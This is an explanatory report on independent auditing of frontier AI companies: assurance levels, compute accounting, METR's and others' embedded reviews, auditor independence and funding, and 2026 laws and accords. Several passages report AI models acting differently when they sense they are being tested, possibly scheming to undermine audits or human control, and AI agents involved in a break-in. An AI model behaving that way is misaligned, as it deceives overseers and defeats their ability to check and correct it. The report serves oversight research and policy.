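AAL-3 relies on compute accounting, which means tracking what all of a company's computing power was used for. A hypothetical company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its logs account for 70 million, the missing two million are too few to hide a training run that needs five million. But three such months would leave six million unexplained, which could hide the whole run, so the auditor has to add up the gaps over time. The auditor also has to check that work logged as answering customers wasn't training, and that the company hasn't rented chips elsewhere. Even then, the result depends on the monitoring equipment working, the hardware being genuine and at least one auditor being honest and competent.

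An AAL-4 auditor tries to remove even those assumptions. The chips produce signed evidence of what they are and how they are set up, separate teams check each other's conclusions, inspectors arrive at short notice, and employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues have in mind agreements between rivals such as the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat. The auditor would still have to assume that the cryptography is sound and that nobody has invented a way around the checks.

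### What assessors had done by December 2026

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues considered whether Anthropic's deployed models might take harmful actions of their own accord and so contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with METR's review and one by its own staff.

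METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and their use inside and outside the company. Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could judge whether the public version hid anything important. METR also examined test results, safeguards and details of how Anthropic had deployed the models. It had more access than in any of its previous evaluations, and it agreed with Anthropic's assessment. But METR checked Anthropic's argument largely against evidence that Anthropic had chosen, so it could catch bad reasoning more easily than it could notice that an experiment was missing.

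METR's later *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places. The review also worked a little like live certification, because METR assessed a version dated 11 February, then a revised one it received on 3 March, and promised a further update if the public text changed enough to affect its opinion. In May METR (2026) followed a similar procedure for Anthropic's argument about the risks of models automating research and development.

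The August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in went deeper into what the agents had done. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board. They spent roughly $400,000 in API credits on the analysis, which is within the estimated cost of an entire AAL-1 audit. However, they examined one incident, not the company's ordinary practices.

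METR's access at Anthropic appears to be the deepest so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Amodei has said that the company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that decisions about redaction would still be political and commercial. She also called embedding auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

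OpenAI moved more cautiously, signing agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement gave them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

Brundage and his co-authors expected AAL-2 to be possible by early to mid-2026. By then, METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports included some elements of AAL-2, notably access to unredacted documents, but they covered particular arguments about risk rather than the company's wider practices. The work inside Anthropic could reach AAL-2 or beyond, since their paper suggests embedded auditors as a low-technology route to continuous monitoring. But by early December that work had been under way for only about seven weeks, and AAL-2 takes months. The forecast was about when such audits would become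 feasible, so it may have been roughly right even if companies were slower to allow them.

### Whether the tests can keep up

An auditor with complete access still needs tests that work. Krywko reported that nobody had settled what a rigorous AI audit requires, and described an experiment that shows one difficulty. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length with people who seemed to work for AI companies. An auditor in the company's office might therefore see a more careful model than a customer would.

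Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, said newer ones no longer visibly do this, so gray-box access may not expose the problem. Chiodo suggested sampling how models behave when nothing indicates that they are being observed. Steinhardt was unconvinced, because samples of past behaviour don't help people anticipate new problems. Sampling could still show that a model behaves differently when tested, but not how it would act in a new situation.

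Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites models' awareness of being tested as one reason to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo has been preparing to do embedded work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute developers' specific safety claims, much as Brundage has argued since 2020. It warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings.

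Auditors also increasingly depend on AI to do their work. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not read all the transcripts themselves and acknowledged delegating much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Hall and Thompson asked how such investigators could know whether one AI's account of another was true. People can check a sample of the AI's conclusions against the original transcripts, but they may not notice an important passage that the AI left out.

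BenchRisk, a tool from AVERI, partly addresses the problem of weak tests. It rates benchmarks instead of models, so that people can judge how likely a benchmark is to mislead them before they rely on its scores. That should help auditors avoid badly designed tests, but it won't show whether a particular model has recognised that a well-designed test is a test.

In January, Brundage and colleagues thought there were "at least a few months" before AI systems could scheme in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. Auditors can no longer count on that margin. The assurance levels also offer less protection against a scheming model than against a dishonest company. Better records can bring an auditor steadily closer to knowing whether a company carried out a secret training run. But an auditor could have every record the company holds and still not know whether a model will behave safely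 next month, because predicting that depends partly on how well anyone understands the model.

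## Who would audit, who would pay and why companies would take part

Brundage and colleagues want a broad pool of private auditors, partly because weak tests are easier to notice when several organisations use different methods. The pool could include start-ups, law firms, accounting firms, computer security testers and nonprofits such as METR. Few of these could audit a whole developer alone, so a lead auditor would hire specialists, for example in biological weapons, and take responsibility for the final report. A nonprofit with government-approved standards would oversee the auditors and could withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

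### Why neither government nor the market is enough

Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have enough experts or act quickly enough. Government salaries make it hard to recruit people whom AI companies also want. Brundage and colleagues also worry that one government could capture the oversight body, which would make its findings less credible in other countries.

Customers, investors and insurers could demand audits even if no law required them, but some developers have little reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritise releasing products. Other developers may gain in the short term by cutting corners. Market pressure also doesn't account for harm to people who never bought the product. If criminals use a stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, patients suffer even if the developer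 loses no customers.

Brundage had discussed a similar mix of public and private control with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later co-wrote the 2026 paper. In *on private governance*, Ball defined the idea as standards and other mechanisms developed outside government but with government oversight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that private bodies authorised by government certify developers that volunteer. In return, those developers would get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

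In *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal* (March 2025), Brundage wrote that Ball's plan had appealing properties and deserved a serious hearing, partly because it might survive in the political climate of the time. The two exchanged comments on a shared document without reaching a conclusion, and Brundage wasn't sure he endorsed everything he had written there, so the dialogue doesn't establish that he supported the plan.

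In their 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues are especially wary of the legal protection. They think it is easiest to justify when a user knowingly misuses a system in a way that even best practices could not plausibly prevent. They warn that broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht liked Ball's general vision but saw limits to it if AI becomes transformative or governments start treating it as a security matter. These limits are a problem for private auditing too, because a secret military project has no insurer or corporate customer to satisfy.

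### When the audited company pays

Philanthropists and AI companies together pay for most outside assessments of frontier AI. When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor knows that it could lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned slightly more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it, so it risked losing a lot of income if it upset Enron's managers. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and restricted the consulting that auditors can sell to companies they audit.

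Companies still paid their auditors after those reforms, and independence rules cannot prevent every failure. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for years. The Financial Times reported that EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of checking with the bank that supposedly held much of the money. An AI auditor who accepts a developer's own summary of its test results could make the same mistake, even if someone else pays the fee.

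Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards against financial pressure:

- Lead auditors own no shares directly in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team discloses theirs.
- Auditors disclose other financial ties, and people wait for a cooling-off period before moving between a developer and its auditor.
- The fee does not depend on the findings, and the auditor keeps auditing separate from consulting.
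- No client supplies so much of an auditor's income that losing it would threaten the auditor's independence.

They allow exceptions because so few people have the skills. For example, someone who recently left a developer might do a narrow technical job for the lead auditor if the auditor justifies and discloses the arrangement.

The limit on the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client is hard to apply to frontier AI. Financial auditing typically uses a threshold of 10% or 15% of the audit firm's annual fees. An auditor whose clients all pay the same would need at least seven to stay below 15% and ten to get down to 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire it.

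The auditor could meet the limit by earning money elsewhere. If six developers each supplied 10% of its fees, the other 40% would have to come from other clients. An auditor with only two frontier clients would need to earn 80% elsewhere. A large accounting firm could do this easily, but the limit could exclude a small organisation that only studies frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher threshold might be necessary, though they don't propose a number. Raising it would help specialists survive by letting them depend more on each client.

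A limit on fees would also leave assessors dependent on developers for access. METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*), but it still needs them to grant it access. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may soften or withhold findings to keep that access.

### Other people who could pay

In an appendix on payment, Brundage and colleagues describe several alternatives, which could also be combined:

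- **Insurers** could pay auditors to estimate the risks they insure.
- **Regulators** could run a fund that pays for audits.
- **Business customers** in regulated or high-stakes industries could pay for audits of the systems they use.
- **The industry** could pay a levy to an independent body, which would then pay the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention. Insurers want accurate audits only where they cover the losses, and Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for ordinary business risks than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Insurers might therefore pay for careful checks on whether an agent deletes customers' files, but for little work on catastrophes that no policy would cover.

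A levy would spread the cost without tying an auditor's income to one company. For example, a 0.01% levy on $50 billion in combined annual developer revenue would raise $5 million a year, enough for five AAL-2 audits at the paper's minimum estimate of $1 million each. But auditors would still compete to please developers if each developer could choose its own auditor, so the independent body would have to assign the auditors as well as pay them.

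The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an organisation that would accredit and fund evaluators. The paper objects that AI safety claims still rest on tests by the companies or by assessors they selected. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular model because there is little evidence about which would work, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Under the White House accord, which could create the largest group of new audits so far, each company instead hires its own auditor.

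### The "bronze standard"

In December 2025 eight organisations, including AVERI, METR and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. AVERI staff helped write the first standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. The evaluator has to disclose who it is, what it examined, any conflicts of interest, and any limits on its access or on what it could publish. The company being evaluated cannot control the evaluator or make payment depend on the result.

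Brundage called AEF-1 a great start but an early "bronze standard". He wanted a more detailed "gold standard" that would specify, for instance, when companies should discuss their training processes with an auditor and how to do so securely.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argued that even AEF-1's independence rules have many gaps. The rules cover whether anyone on the team works for the evaluated company at the time of the assessment, but not jobs they recently left, past consulting, or jobs they are discussing. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that one person on a METR assessment of Anthropic had been talking to Anthropic about a job, although the checklist correctly recorded no simultaneous employment.

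Readers of the assessment could learn about the job talks because METR itself disclosed them. But METR disclosed more than the checklist required, and a less careful evaluator could have left the talks out.

Bak-Coleman also pointed out that AEF-1 does not expressly stop a company's rival from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies how AI models work internally, in 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman found no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. The arrangement is still awkward, because most rules about auditors' independence guard against leniency, whereas a rival might prefer a harsh report.

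AEF-1 is weaker than the 2026 paper, which calls for cooling-off periods. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists cooling-off periods among the rules for its four assessors. Bak-Coleman's criticisms are therefore good reasons to replace AEF-1 with a stricter standard, which Brundage already wanted. They are a more serious problem for anyone who treats meeting AEF-1 as proof of independence.

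### Who would check the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. It would set standards for auditors, accredit them, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation for serious failures. As a private organisation, it could pay its staff more than a government agency could, but a government would have final approval of its standards.

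An inspector could test an audit's quality by giving a second team the same access and asking it to repeat the work. If the first team found a model's filters reliable and the second broke them in a day, the inspector would want to know why. Agreement between the teams would be more reassuring, though both could make the same mistake if they used the same bad test.

To prevent capture, the body would have several sources of funding and many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could appoint and remove members. That might make its findings credible in more countries, but governments that disagree about AI could block appointments or demand incompatible standards.

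Such a body needs legislation, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that philanthropists, investors and others fund public reports on auditors' quality in the meantime. Brundage expected AVERI to do some of this work itself, using only "soft pressure". AVERI would then review fellow members of the AI Evaluator Forum against a standard its own staff helped write. This may be acceptable temporarily in a small field, but it lacks the separation of roles that AVERI recommends for others.

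### What would make a company agree

Companies already have some reasons to invite outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum noted that assessors can supply expertise a developer lacks and make its safety claims more believable. Brundage and colleagues don't expect these benefits to persuade every developer, so they look to five kinds of outside pressure.

Some insurers have started to exclude harms from AI, while others sell special policies for them. Many ordinary policies are unclear about who would pay. If governments settled this, a business might find it had to pay for an AI system's mistakes itself, or pay extra to insure against them. It would then have a financial reason to choose an audited system, and developers would have a reason to offer one.

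A health ministry or defence department could require an audit at a stated assurance level before buying AI services. Governments can do this without regulating the whole industry, but it has no effect on developers that don't sell to them.

Brundage wants investors and business customers to ask about safety and security before they commit money. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November came shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Investors could have used it, but the timing doesn't show that they asked for it.

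Brundage and colleagues want a legal "safe harbour" for auditors who test in good faith and handle secrets responsibly. An auditor may be much poorer than the company it examines, and a lawsuit could ruin the auditor if an honest report lowered the company's share price. The safe harbour should not leave injured people with nobody to sue. Developers could offer part of this protection now by promising in contracts not to retaliate against testers or suspend their accounts.

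A law could require audits of every developer above some threshold, including companies that ignore the other incentives, but legislators would have to decide what auditors should check. Existing laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy and set few rules about what the policy must contain.

Insurance and government purchasing don't appear to have led to any of the deeper assessments so far. Companies have agreed to those voluntarily, and the pace quickened after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mowshowitz, Sam Altman responded to a pledge from Anthropic by making a similar one on 12 September, promising to embed evaluators at OpenAI. Competition may have encouraged caution here, though Brundage has long feared it would do the opposite.

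Europe has gone somewhat further than voluntary pledges. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors, and signing makes it easier to show that they comply with the AI Act. But as of January 2026, Meta and Chinese developers had not signed, and a shortage of assessors lets signatories avoid the evaluations.

### The rules of 2026

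California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes its logic as letting companies design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. The trade publication The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that California requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

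Neither law requires developers to hire an independent auditor, but both help auditors by forcing companies to make claims that someone could check. Brundage and colleagues suggested building audit requirements on top of laws like these.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. But an annual audit can be shallow, and the law will do little for safety if companies can choose lenient auditors or give them only a few documents.

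The White House accord will produce auditors sooner. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the voluntary accord on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

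Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that in December Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to set minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January. The auditors may therefore start before the companies have finished writing the standards they will be checked against. An auditor could usefully say that a draft standard is too weak, but one who helps write it will later be judging their own work.

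Each company chooses its own auditor and sets its own internal standards. The December commitments don't specify how much access auditors will get, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The accord could lead to audits like those Brundage proposes if the companies want them, but it would also allow much less.

Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling the accord. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* announces a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people have four months to study whether models try to undermine human control, and Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work. Both projects could find important problems, but they cover only part of one of the four kinds of risk that Brundage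 and colleagues want audits to include. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers, like Mowshowitz, thought the programme fell short of OpenAI's promise.

OpenAI has also tried to influence what assessors do. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published four areas and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication. A developer knows where its systems are weakest and can make useful suggestions, but an independent auditor has to be free to ignore them.

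On 18 September, eleven days before the accord, Brundage was among more than 100 people who signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for access equal to that of a company's highly privileged employees, several evaluators at each company, direct contact with its board, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They also said evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies. The accord's December commitments guarantee none of these conditions, although a company could adopt all of them.

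### Whether there are enough auditors

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time assessing frontier AI at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. They put Apollo's staff at 15 to 20, so a team of six would have been at least 30% of the organisation. If all six companies in the accord hosted two teams of that size, the teams would need 72 people in total. That is possible, but would leave far fewer people for other developers, government testing and research on better methods.

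Brundage and colleagues propose training academics as auditors, since they already have many of the right technical skills, and combining specialists with large accounting firms. They think auditors could probably provide the lower levels of assurance for every company fairly soon, but not the highest. If a law required too many audits too quickly, auditors might do poor work to meet the deadline. Illinois does not require audits until 2028, which gives auditors time to recruit.

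Even a large auditing profession could end up box-ticking. A company that knows exactly which tests an auditor will run may work on passing them instead of making its system safer. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals fixed and let auditors vary the tests. But giving auditors more discretion makes it easier for a company to shop around for a favourable opinion, so their approach depends on a strong body to inspect the auditors.

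### Whether the auditors are too close to each other

Curi reported in September that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Critics have also attacked some evaluators, including people at METR, for ties to effective altruism. Effective altruists try to use evidence to find the best ways to help others, and many think advanced AI could cause human extinction.

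One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials also replied that AI research has always been a small community and that former employees of AI companies are well suited to evaluating models.

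Skill is a good reason to hire such people, but it doesn't remove the conflict. AVERI has the same overlap. Ball advised it at its launch and now works at OpenAI, and one of its donors, Coefficient Giving, has long funded causes associated with effective altruism.

The two accusations concern different errors. Someone who fears extinction might exaggerate a danger, while someone who hopes to work for a developer might play it down. One person could have both biases, and they would not necessarily cancel out. Hiring auditors from outside these circles would help, but it would introduce other interests. Booz Allen, for example, evaluates AI for clients and is also a large defence contractor.

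Brundage and the other signatories of the September letter asked companies to use several evaluators with different viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements. Readers could then compare the conclusions of an evaluator who fears catastrophe with those of one who doesn't. This comparison works only if the company gives both evaluators the same evidence and someone other than the company chooses them.
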